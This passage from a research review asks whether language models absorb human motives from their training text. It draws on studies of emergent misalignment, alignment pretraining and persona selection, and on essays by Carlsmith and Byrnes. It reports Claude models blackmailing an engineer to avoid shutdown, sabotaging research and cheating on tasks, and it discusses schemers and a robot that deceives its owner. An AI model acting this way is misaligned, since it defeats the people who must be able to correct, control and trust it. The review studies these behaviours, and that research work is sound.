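Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training examples less surprising, which reduces the pressure to make general changes to the model. Suppose a network chooses between two responses and gives probability p to the one in the training data. With the usual error measure, gradient descent raises that response's score in proportion to 1 − p. In the example with two personas, unrequested insecure code has a probability of 0.0149, so 1 − p is about 0.985. If the user requests the code and both personas comply 95% of the time, 1 − p is only 0.05, about 20 times smaller.

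This differs slightly from the explanation that Marks and colleagues emphasise. They compare inoculation to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. The comparison fits a request for insecure code, because the request makes writing it innocent. An instruction to be evil makes malice expected in that one context without making it innocent, so training puts less pressure on the network to make the Assistant malicious everywhere else.

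The unusual tastes are hard to explain with the persona account. Few people would infer from a fondness for bad recorder playing that someone wants to harm humanity. Tan and colleagues propose that the model nonetheless treats these answers as signs of bad intent. If so, a network's personas sometimes combine traits that don't go together in people, and the network learns a distorted copy of human personality from human text.

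Tan and colleagues found that instructions such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in their inoculated models. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a similar GPT-4.1 model, which was trained on insecure code with the instruction to be malicious. It showed misalignment even when the test began with "You are a direct, honest assistant". The training may have taught the network to behave badly whenever an instruction of that general form comes first. An assistant that passes the usual tests can therefore still adopt a malicious persona in other contexts.

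### Changing how pretraining text portrays AI

In these experiments, researchers altered a model that had already learned from human text, but Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the pretraining text itself. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the material about AI. Each model then chose between two actions in more than 4,000 questions. One question was whether the model would make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own.

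For two of the models, the researchers added documents in which AI systems faced such choices and behaved well or badly. Other language models wrote these documents, which made up about 1% of the training text. The researchers included none for about a third of the questions, to see whether any effect would spread to those questions too.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices on questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices on other questions |
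|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

A model guessing at random between two options would make the misaligned choice 50% of the time. The rise from 45% to 51% therefore leaves the model close to guessing, and it did not extend to the other questions. The fall to 9% and 6% is much more convincing. Removing discussion of AI helped less than adding good examples, perhaps because many of the added documents showed an AI considering the harmful action and explaining why it chose the other option.

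The difference persisted after post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same further training and then instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model pretrained on ordinary text still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one whose pretraining included text about aligned AI. The model whose pretraining included text about misaligned AI did better after post-training than the one pretrained on ordinary text, so the effects of early text are not simply additive. Pretraining on text about well-behaved AI also did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

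These results bear on whether intelligence brings good motives. Across seven tests of ability, the model pretrained on ordinary text averaged 0.49, and the versions also trained on documents about aligned AI averaged 0.45 to 0.47. Models of nearly equal ability made very different choices because of a small fraction of their text. But the models were small, answered short questions, and had no reinforcement learning on task rewards, and the researchers trained only one of each kind. The added documents were about AI characters, so the experiment shows that text can shape how an AI behaves, but it doesn't measure how much human sympathy or rivalry comes from ordinary human writing.

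### Stories, reasons and how far they generalise

Anthropic has run related experiments on much more capable models. In earlier tests with invented scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined whether post-training had accidentally encouraged this and concluded that it had mostly failed to cover such situations. The company's safety training consisted largely of ordinary conversations, so when a model had to act on its own with software tools, it fell back on what pretraining text had taught it about AI characters. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage cancer research when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, which suggests its better behaviour was partly tied to the Claude persona.

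Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which states how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why, and on stories about admirable AI characters. In the best case, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Some showed a character setting boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations, and described its inner life as a novel would.

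Training on the right actions alone was less effective than training that also included the reasons for them. The researchers made about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined to misbehave in a scenario very similar to the tests. Training on these reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests. When the assistant in the transcripts also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and more data of this kind reduced it to about 1%.

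In another set of conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of transcripts that resembled the tests, and the model trained on the advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

The persona selection model offers a plausible explanation. Many characters would refuse to blackmail someone once, including a selfish one who expected to be caught. Fewer would explain the refusal by citing privacy, coercion and the limits of their own authority. The reasons are therefore better evidence of character than the refusal, though a model could learn to recite reasons that don't govern its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, so the training had not led them to fully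 adopt the persona.

The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat on training tasks that reward cheating.

More recently, however, Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice data, since *Teaching Claude Why* also found that some training spread much further than other training. But if the Assistant were a single, coherent character, improving it in one setting should usually improve it in others. The frequent failures suggest either that the character is less unified than a person's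 or that something besides character affects what the system does.

Learning why a language model acted as it did is getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, so researchers increasingly have to look inside the network.

### Text passes on fear and rivalry as well as sympathy

The people who wrote the training text felt sympathy and loyalty, but also envy, fear of death and a desire for revenge. The pretraining objective does not favour the attractive motives, because correctly predicting a bully's next remark reduces a network's error as much as correctly predicting a nurse's. If text transmits evolved drives, pretraining should transmit the whole set, with the biases that natural selection gave it.

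Some behaviour of trained models seems inherited from humans. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology", although it does not eat. This shows that the network sometimes makes the Assistant speak as if it were human, but not that it craves sugar. Gemini 2.5 Pro's expressions of panic while playing Pokémon are more interesting, because its reasoning got worse when they appeared, which developers would have no reason to reward. Marks and colleagues think such emotional language probably arises because the network predicts what a human in the Assistant's position would express.

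In human writing, characters who are forced to work often come to hate the people responsible. Marks and colleagues conclude that if the network represents the Assistant as mistreated in this way, it may also predict that the Assistant will take revenge, whether or not any AI system is conscious. Training the Assistant to deny having feelings might only teach the network that the Assistant is hiding them. They therefore recommend treating the Assistant as if it had moral status and finding ways for it to be genuinely comfortable with its work.

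The blackmail experiments are harder to interpret. A model that resists being shut down might have inherited something like a fear of death. It might be continuing the kind of story in which AI characters usually fight for survival. Or it might have reasoned that it must keep running to achieve the goal it was given, as instrumental convergence predicts. *Teaching Claude Why* quotes a model arguing that decommissioning would prevent it from serving American interests. This fits the third explanation, but it also fits the second, because a character in a story about dangerous AI would say the same thing.

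Post-training could in principle keep the sympathy and remove the rivalry, but selecting a kind persona does little to remove drives that kind and unkind people share. Nearly every kind character in human writing wants to stay alive, so learning that the Assistant is kind barely changes the probability that it will want to stay alive. Marks and colleagues note that fiction contains few characters who are comfortable with being switched off, modified or copied. If developers want an assistant like that, they may have to write the examples themselves, as Anthropic has tried to do with its constitution and stories.

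Text is also a selective record of people. Murder is far more common in crime novels than in life, and few people write about the small favours they do every day. A network therefore learns from what people choose to write, which is a further filter on top of natural selection. (Heylighen argues that a model could learn human values from text without the bodily drives behind them.)

Writers also invent minds that did not evolve. Marks and colleagues wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a phrase about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. The researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal, which is familiar from discussions of AI takeover. The goal is almost as far from an animal's motives as Bostrom's example of wanting to count grains of sand. The model learned of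 it from human writing, so learning from people does not confine a model to motives that people have.

### Is the persona the only source of agency?

A sincerely kind Assistant would make the whole system kind only if nothing else in the system had goals. If the network had its own aims and used the Assistant to pursue them, the Assistant's kindness would be a means to those aims, like the honesty of a shopkeeper who wants to keep customers. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a system's behaviour the Assistant persona explains, and they describe a range of possibilities.

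At one extreme, the network is like a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask. It has its own alien goals and could drop the mask. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system or a simulated world, with no aims beyond producing the Assistant's behaviour. All the agency then belongs to the Assistant, just as a person's goals belong to the person and not to the laws of physics.

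In between, the network might have a simple mechanism for choosing among personas. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers reward it for answering questions well but denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate Alice lying, or to switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. Bob would truthfully say he knew nothing about them, so the system would deceive its users without any persona being dishonest, and checking each persona's honesty would not reveal the deception.

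There are reasons to think personas explain most of what current systems do. Post-training mainly rewards conversation that a helpful person could produce, and the network already has the machinery to simulate helpful people. Marks and colleagues expect gradient descent to reuse that machinery, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. They also report that when post-trained models are given text that isn't formatted as a conversation, they usually continue it much as base models do, with no sign of a separate agenda.

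One of their experiments complicates this. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. The user would ask a question about dice if it landed heads, or request a program for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The network had to continue the user's message rather than write the Assistant's reply, so the Assistant could not affect how the coin landed. The network gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, the post-trained model consistently favoured the outcome that would lead to a task the Assistant prefers, while the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

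A network with its own preferences would produce this result. So would a network whose post-training had spread the Assistant's traits to other characters, or had taught it to write stories that end the way the Assistant would prefer. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations strongly favour any of these explanations.

A network can be an agent without having a persona. Networks that started from random weights have learned to pursue victory in chess and Go at a superhuman level, with no human games to imitate and no human character to copy. Post-training starts from a network that can already play many human characters, so there is less need for a new source of agency, but more post-training gives gradient descent more opportunity to build one. Marks and colleagues had not noticed personas becoming a poorer guide to behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training.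 But they thought it plausible that the persona selection model would become much less useful as post-training grew further, especially if developers trained AI systems to run factories or interpret industrial sensors, because human writing offers no obvious character to play for those tasks.

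## How far do trained models resemble human minds when tested?

If human writing passes human drives to a language model, the model should resemble people in ways that researchers can measure. It could resemble them in its behaviour, its internal representations or its methods of computation, and likeness at one of these levels doesn't guarantee likeness at another. For example, a schoolchild and a pocket calculator both answer 95 when asked for 36 + 59, so their behaviour matches. Their internal representations differ, because the calculator stores the numbers in binary and the child probably thinks in tens and units. Their methods of computation, the steps from question to answer, also differ.

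### Predicting people's choices

Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, is an ambitious attempt to make a model behave like people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) turned the records of 160 psychology experiments into text and trained Llama to predict what each person chose. The records cover more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people.

The researchers scored each model by the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the choice a person actually made, so lower scores are better. For people left out of its training data, Centaur scored 0.44, which is equivalent to giving every actual choice a probability of 64%. The original Llama scored 0.58 (56%), and models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments scored 0.56 (57%). Centaur also predicted choices well in experiments outside its training data, including some on moral decisions and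 economic games.

Predicting a person's next choice is an easier test than behaving like a person. Suppose someone plays two slot machines 100 times and switches machines once, after the first stops paying. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right 98 times out of 99, but a program that chose by this rule would never switch machines.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, therefore let Centaur play by itself. One slot machine paid out 80% of the time for 50 rounds and 20% afterwards. In some runs Centaur never adapted to the change, and the original Llama adapted more convincingly. Centaur also made many more errors than people on a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. In a third task, people explore more when they have more rounds left. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur explored much as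 people do, but Namazova and colleagues found that it did not show this effect.

Most language models have no special training on psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested three families of them on experiments with 208,021 participants. Post-training made models worse at predicting people's behavior in almost every comparison with the base model. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. Both are below 0.2, which psychologists usually call a small difference. But in the Qwen family, the drop from instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models were getting better at these predictions.

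Telling a model the participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference, but training on human choices helped. Centaur, for example, improved by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it had not been trained on. These results suggest that models get much of their likeness to people from human text, and that further training can increase or reduce that likeness depending on what developers train for.

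### Choosing what to learn

Most psychology experiments give people a goal, so they reveal little about which goals a mind would choose. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game where players chose which of six potions to brew. Players had 144 turns to use as they liked and discovered each recipe by trial and error. They then took a surprise test on all the recipes.

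People spread their choices almost evenly over the six potions. They often practised recipes they had already found, although nobody had offered a reward for learning. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse on the test, because they tended to find one working recipe and keep using it. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all the recipes and matched people on several measures, but its runs varied less than people did. For all five models, including Centaur, the typical run was further from the nearest human player than people were from one another.

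This is closer to a test of drives than most of the evidence, since people seemed to learn partly out of curiosity. The simulated bird that Singh and colleagues rewarded mainly for novelty shows why selection might favour curiosity. But GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main experiment, and when the researchers encouraged step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5's and Qwen3's performance dropped less on the surprise test. A player that expects no test also has good reason to keep brewing a potion it knows, so the result may reflect how models understood the game as much as a lack of curiosity.

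### Which people do models resemble?

Human populations differ a great deal, so a model can resemble some more than others. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) draws on a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 everyday situations, such as someone flirting or reading a newspaper in a particular place. The researchers asked four models to estimate each society's average ratings.

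| Model | Differences between societies, as a share of those in the survey | Average correlation with the survey across societies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

All four models understated the differences between societies, and for many situations their answers only weakly reflected which societies were more permissive. They did better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in those areas. Asking in local languages helped a little.

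When Eriksson and colleagues did not name a society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth, the United States came second. But these ratings were not especially close to Americans' actual survey answers. When the researchers ranked all 90 societies by how closely their answers matched each model's ratings, the United States came between 4th and 24th.

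Surveys of broader values also show a Western tilt. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that models answering as a "typical person" give answers like those of people in Catholic European countries. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) measured how much of the variety in each country's real answers survives when a model simulates its people. In a family of models with 70 billion parameters, 70 to 87% survived for Western, rich and democratic countries, but only 11 to 60% for others. Alignment training widened this gap in the larger models, while a family of smaller models had only a small gap at every stage of training.

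These results suggest that if human text transmits human drives, it does so unevenly. But the surveys tested how well models describe or imitate people. How much a model cares about Algerians need not depend on how well it knows what they consider rude.

### Human concepts inside a network

Models and people can behave alike for many reasons, so researchers also compare activity inside networks and brains. Binz and colleagues used scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in a learning task. They tried to predict the activity of each brain region from the activity of a network given the same task. Centaur's activity gave better predictions than Llama's, although Centaur's training included no brain data. In a second test, with scans of people reading short sentences, Centaur's advantage averaged only 0.007 on the correlation scale.

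Such correlations show that a network's activity contains some of the same information as the brain's, but they are weak evidence that the two organise it in the same way. One system can help predict another without resembling it, as a thermometer outside a shop can help predict ice-cream sales.

Other studies compare models' concepts with people's. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Changde Du and colleagues repeatedly gave models three objects and asked which was the odd one out. From 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects, they worked out 66 dimensions that explained the choices, and many corresponded to ideas people use, such as being an animal or food. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), by Chen Shani and colleagues, found that the groupings inside language models matched human categories much better than chance.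 But the models poorly matched people's judgments of how typical each member of a category is. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example.

Concepts related to motives matter most for this subject. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt various emotions, and recorded the pattern of network activity that went with each of 171 emotion words. Similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, had similar patterns. The patterns differed mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotions were, which are also the main differences psychologists find when people rate emotions.

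These patterns affect what the model does. When the researchers amplified the pattern for desperation, Claude became more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks it could not solve honestly. Amplifying the pattern for calm had the opposite effect. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the patterns changed the behaviour in the way a human reader would expect.

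The patterns differ from human moods, which can last for hours and affect much of what a person does. They mostly followed whichever emotion was relevant to the text the model was reading or writing, including the emotions of other characters. The experiments show that a network trained on human writing can organise emotions much as people do and use them when it acts, as one would expect if it were simulating a character with emotions, but they don't show that Claude feels anything.

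### Two routes to the same sum

A network can share people's concepts but compute with them differently. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two routes at once, one that estimated the rough size of the answer and another that found its last digit, 5, by adding 6 and 9. If the estimate is from 88 to 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

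When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers found no carrying step in the computation they traced. The model probably learned this explanation from human text, which contains many descriptions of carrying. The method it actually used came from being trained to produce correct answers, and it suits a network that can do many computations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence.

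A model's account of how it reached an answer can be more human-like than the process it used. This mismatch is not in itself inhuman, since people also describe their own thinking inaccurately. A model's account of its motives could be mismatched too. It could attribute a kind act to sympathy because people explain kind acts that way, whatever had produced the act.

Centaur raises a similar problem. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that Centaur's makers treat its success at reproducing human behaviour as a sign that it shares some of the mechanisms of human thought. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this by removing the instructions from four tasks, or replacing them with an order to always choose the letter J. A model that followed this order would have predicted people's choices badly, but Centaur still predicted them better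 than the psychologists' models did on all four tasks. On two of the four, it did so even when it could see only the earlier choices.

Centaur seems to have learned patterns in people's choices, such as repeating or alternating, that have little to do with the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* also attributes much of its advantage to these patterns. The original instructions did improve its predictions, so it does not ignore the task. But a model that relies heavily on such patterns can predict a person's choices without solving the problem the way the person does. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because the same approach could predict almost any data with statistical regularities, whether or not people produced them.

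### A network that never saw a human game

Language models learn from people and also do tasks that people do, so either could explain why they resemble us. DeepMind's program AlphaZero helps separate these explanations because it learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself. Any human chess concept inside it must therefore have come from the task or from some general tendency of such networks.

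In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's neural network. They used probes, which are simple formulas for reading a concept off the network's internal activity. If a probe can be used to work out how exposed a king is, for example, the network carries that information in an accessible form. They found many concepts that people use, including threats, king safety and piece mobility, and these became easier to read as AlphaZero trained.

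AlphaZero also came to value pieces much as people do. Chess books usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. During training, the values that best explained AlphaZero's judgements moved close to these numbers. The number and value of the pieces influenced its judgements first, and subtler factors such as king safety became important later. Human beginners often learn in a similar order.

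AlphaZero resembled human players less in how its opening moves changed over time. In early recorded games, players mostly began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and later generations broadened their choices. AlphaZero started by trying many first moves and gradually narrowed them down.

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for, so they are bound to miss concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for such concepts. They looked for patterns in the network's activity that influenced its choice of moves, and kept those that could be taught to another network and were not typical of human games. They then gave four leading grandmasters chess positions that illustrated the concepts.

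The grandmasters first tried to solve some of the positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves, then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four improved, though four players are too few to measure by how much. Some of the moves went against usual human principles, such as by giving up material for a distant advantage or combining plans that players normally keep separate. The grandmasters' improvement suggests that AlphaZero's play contained ideas that were new to experts but that they could learn.

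A trained model can resemble human minds because of its task, even without any human data. A queen is more useful than a pawn to any chess player, so a strong player of any origin will probably learn to value queens more. Similarly, a language model might have learned some of its human-like concepts because they are useful for understanding the world, in which case it would have learned them from other data too.

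Systems trained on a task learn what helps with that task, and sympathy doesn't help in chess. AlphaZero values a rook as we do but has none of our social motives. It is good evidence that minds made in different ways can come to understand the same things, but it provides no evidence that they will develop the same motives. An equivalent test for prosocial drives would require a system that had learned to deal with other agents without any human data, in a setting where kindness was not simply the best way to win.

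### Shanahan's exotic minds

Murray Shanahan argues that fluent speech makes language models look more familiar than they are. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he says their behaviour is very human-like on the surface but calls what goes on underneath "radically exotic". Humans learn language by dealing with other people in a shared world, whereas a language model learns by predicting text.

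Shanahan's most striking examples concern time and identity. An operator could pause a language model for a year between two words, and it would still produce the same text. If a cook stopped like that, the pan on the stove would boil over. A user can also return to an earlier point in a conversation and continue it differently, which creates several branches with equal claim to be the same conversation. Shanahan suggests thinking of the model as playing many possible characters at once.

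In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) maps possible minds on two axes, likeness to humans and capacity for consciousness. He considers language models human-like in their use of language but otherwise more exotic than a bee, an octopus or a cat, which all have bodies and share an evolutionary history with us. He admits that the map is philosophically problematic and uses it only as a rhetorical aid.

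Shanahan concludes that simple conversational agents do not literally have needs or desires of their own. An agent that says it wants to survive is playing a role, because it has no body, personal history or lasting memory that would give it a self to preserve. He adds that new abilities can narrow the gap between playing a role and the real thing. For example, an assistant that plays the part of someone sending emails still sends real emails.

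He was writing about systems like those of early 2024, without lasting memory or tool use. Many current systems have both, which weakens some of his reasons for denying them goals. His points about pausing and branching still apply, and they show how differently such a system exists. But we can't predict what it will do from them alone, because a role-played desire to survive could lead to the same actions as a real one.

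### Do alien drives make an AI dangerous?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AIs alien drives that happen to produce rewarded behaviour, much as evolution gave humans a taste for sugar. They think a superintelligent AI would then use its power to create a world that suited those drives and was worthless to people. In his 2025 essay on how human-like safe AI motives need to be, Carlsmith disputes both that the drives will be alien and that alien drives lead to disaster.

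Carlsmith observes that AI models have so far deceived people and resisted being shut down mostly for reasons that people can recognise. Some were trying to finish a task, or to be helpful or harmless in a misguided way. Others had slipped into a familiar character or seemed to value survival for its own sake. He had not seen a model conclude that its ideal world would be worthless to humans and that it should therefore deceive them. He also objects to people who treat each strange incident as evidence that alignment is hard but disregard the many cases in which models behave well.

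This evidence is weaker than it looks, because much of it comes from what models write, and they learned to write from people. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1, as a person would, when it had actually used a different method. Carlsmith also notes that researchers who look inside networks are more likely to report the concepts they can understand. And he calls motives "human-like" if they are built from human concepts, so an AI that wanted only paperclips would count, provided it meant by "paperclips" what we mean. His argument therefore gives some reason to expect motives that people can understand, but not sympathy or loyalty in particular.

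Joe Carlsmith also replies that safety may not require human-like motives. An AI that reshaped the whole future according to its own values would need almost exactly the right values. Carlsmith thinks developers should instead build AIs that follow instructions and refuse certain actions, such as seizing power or resisting shutdown. Refusing the right actions is more like sorting them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. In a December 2025 talk based on the essay, he compares this sorting to image recognition. Image-recognition programs make mistakes no human would make, such as taking a specially altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus, but they usually work well enough on new pictures.

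He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Such an AI is not necessarily dangerous, just as two people can have slightly different ideas of honesty and both be trustworthy. The danger depends on whether the differences show up in situations where the AI could do serious harm.

This depends on how hard the AI looks for exceptions. Suppose schmonesty allows 1% of the harmful plans that honesty would rule out. If the AI considers 10 unrelated plans of this kind, the chance that schmonesty allows at least one is about 10%, and with 1,000 it is more than 99.99%. An AI trying hard to reach a distant goal has a reason to keep looking. Carlsmith recognises this problem and hopes to reduce it by limiting the AI's harmful options as well as shaping its motives. He also points out that an AI with a perfectly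 human idea of honesty could still find a harmful plan that involved no lies.

Carlsmith has considerable reservations, and thinks it quite plausible that current models would turn out to have strange motives if researchers really understood them. As an example, he cites private reasoning that OpenAI and Apollo Research recorded, in which a model considered cheating and wondered who might be watching, while repeating odd phrases about illusions and marinade. His argument also offers little reassurance about schemers, models that behave well in training to gain power later.

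He expects alien motives to make an AI's behaviour harder to predict in new situations, even if the AI isn't deliberately deceptive. He calls the prospect of relying on powerful AIs with such motives "extremely scary", although he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work. If necessary, he would accept the risk with AIs of intermediate ability and use their help to find a way to build superintelligence that does not depend on drives nobody understands.

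## What does reinforcement learning on task rewards leave out?

AlphaZero learned chess from wins and losses alone, and nothing in its training gave it a reason to care about its opponent. Developers now train language models in a similar way on programming and mathematics, using task rewards from automatic checks. People learn from rewards too, but Steven Byrnes, who traces human social motives to fixed reward circuits in the brain, argues that one human reward works differently from task rewards.

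### A reward for approval, real or imagined

Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, calls this signal Approval Reward. Suppose you and Zoe are talking and paying attention to each other. You feel good if she seems pleased and bad if she seems annoyed, so you come to want her to like you and what you do. The signal then spreads to similar situations, including ones where Zoe is absent and you only imagine what she would think. Byrnes suspects this happens thousands of times a day in most people.

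Imagined approval would explain why people take pride in keeping a rule when nobody is watching, and would help explain how they stick to long plans. Byrnes thinks someone who saves for three months to buy a car usually enjoys the plan from the start, because of pride and the thought of friends' admiration, even though the saver seems to be accepting an unpleasant present for a pleasant future. He similarly explains why some people wish they liked homework or did not crave sweets. He thinks people mostly want to have the desires that their friends and heroes would admire.

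The signal can work this way only if it depends on what a person is thinking. Nothing outside your head changes when you imagine Zoe's disappointment, so a reward that depended only on outside events could not respond to it. Byrnes calls such rewards "behaviorist" and says that almost all research on reinforcement learning uses them. For example, an automatic test of computer code checks whether the program works, regardless of why the model wrote it that way.

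### Keeping rules and being noticed keeping them

Byrnes imagines an owner who secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices his robot following a rule. Byrnes predicts that the robot will come to want its owner to notice it following rules, rather than become proud of following them, and that it will deceive him if that works better.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose breaking a rule gains the robot 2 points on its task but costs it 10 if the owner notices, and q is the chance that he does. The robot's average gain from breaking the rule is

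2 − 10q.

This is positive whenever q is below 0.2, so the robot learns to keep the rule in front of its owner and break it elsewhere. Raising the penalty to 100 only lowers the threshold to 0.02. Now suppose the reward also responds to thoughts, and subtracts 3 points whenever the robot considers a plan that it expects its owner to dislike. The average gain becomes

2 − 3 − 10q,

which is negative even when q is zero. This robot has a reason to keep the rule in private.

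The robot also has a reason to deceive itself. It could escape the 3-point penalty by not thinking about its owner's reaction, or by persuading itself that he wouldn't mind. Byrnes describes people doing something similar when they shut out a person whose suffering is unpleasant to think about.

### Which AI systems would have it?

Whether future AI will have anything like Approval Reward depends, for Byrnes, on how people build it. He considers three cases.

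- Language models imitate people, who have Approval Reward, so they behave to some extent as if they had it too. Pessimists reply that this behaviour is fake or fragile and will break down in more powerful models. Byrnes takes no side, partly because he doesn't expect language models to lead to AI with broad human-level abilities.
- Reinforcement-learning agents that don't start from human text will have no Approval Reward unless programmers write it into the reward. This is the kind of system Byrnes does expect, and he says nobody yet knows how to write such a reward.
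- Ideal utility maximisers, the agents of decision theory, always choose what best satisfies their preferences about the world. Byrnes sees no way to fit Approval Reward into this framework. Such an agent wants to keep a desire only because having it helps to bring about what it desires. If it wants to cure cancer, it also wants to go on wanting that until it succeeds, whatever anyone thinks of it.

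Today's leading systems fall between the first two cases. Developers train them first on human text and then with a great deal of reinforcement learning on tasks. It is not yet known how much of what the systems learned from people survives the reinforcement learning.

### How Byrnes would build social drives

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) imagines that someone has built a powerful AI on the same principles as the human brain, but it lies and cheats to get its reward. If its makers asked him what reward to use instead, he would start with two human drives, Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward, the second of which makes people feel good when their friends feel good. Sympathy alone would be dangerous, since an AI that only wanted people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. He hopes that a concern for approval would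 lead the AI to respect what people want.

The design requires the AI to have concepts of human emotions that the reward function can recognise, and to use those concepts when it thinks about people. Those thoughts must then trigger the reward. Byrnes leans towards letting the AI learn from a lot of video and then searching inside the trained AI for the right concepts. To give it experience of approval, he would have people talk to it, set it problems and show pleasure when it solved them.

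He spends much of the essay on how this could fail. The AI might extend its concern to the wrong things. It might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or devote resources to the welfare of teddy bears. It might also learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because how an answer comes across affects the listener immediately.

Another worry is that approval works only among people of roughly equal power. When Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. A far more capable AI could think of lies that nobody would ever catch. But he points out that people sometimes care how they would look to a cartoon character, who will never find anything out. He also doesn't much mind annoying people when he is sure he is right, which suggests he cares about being honest as well as his reputation. He concludes that pride in one's own conduct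 can survive a huge difference in power, but only if it develops in the right way.

He favours starting from something the AI would enjoy for its own sake, such as clearing up its own confusion. He thinks some people who enjoy this come to take pride in being clear and truthful with others, and that an AI might too. He admits that he is unsure of the mechanism and that the plan sounds convoluted.

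Much of the underlying theory is also speculative. Byrnes proposes that a few groups of cells in the hypothalamus produce these rewards, but he presents those groups as hypothetical. Nobody has a full account of human emotions to build from, or knows how strong each reward should be. But the argument about the robot and its owner depends only on the difference between a reward for results and one that also responds to thoughts.

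### Sharing twenty tokens

Games from experimental economics give some evidence about how language models treat others after different kinds of training. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally, so a player who gives c tokens ends up with

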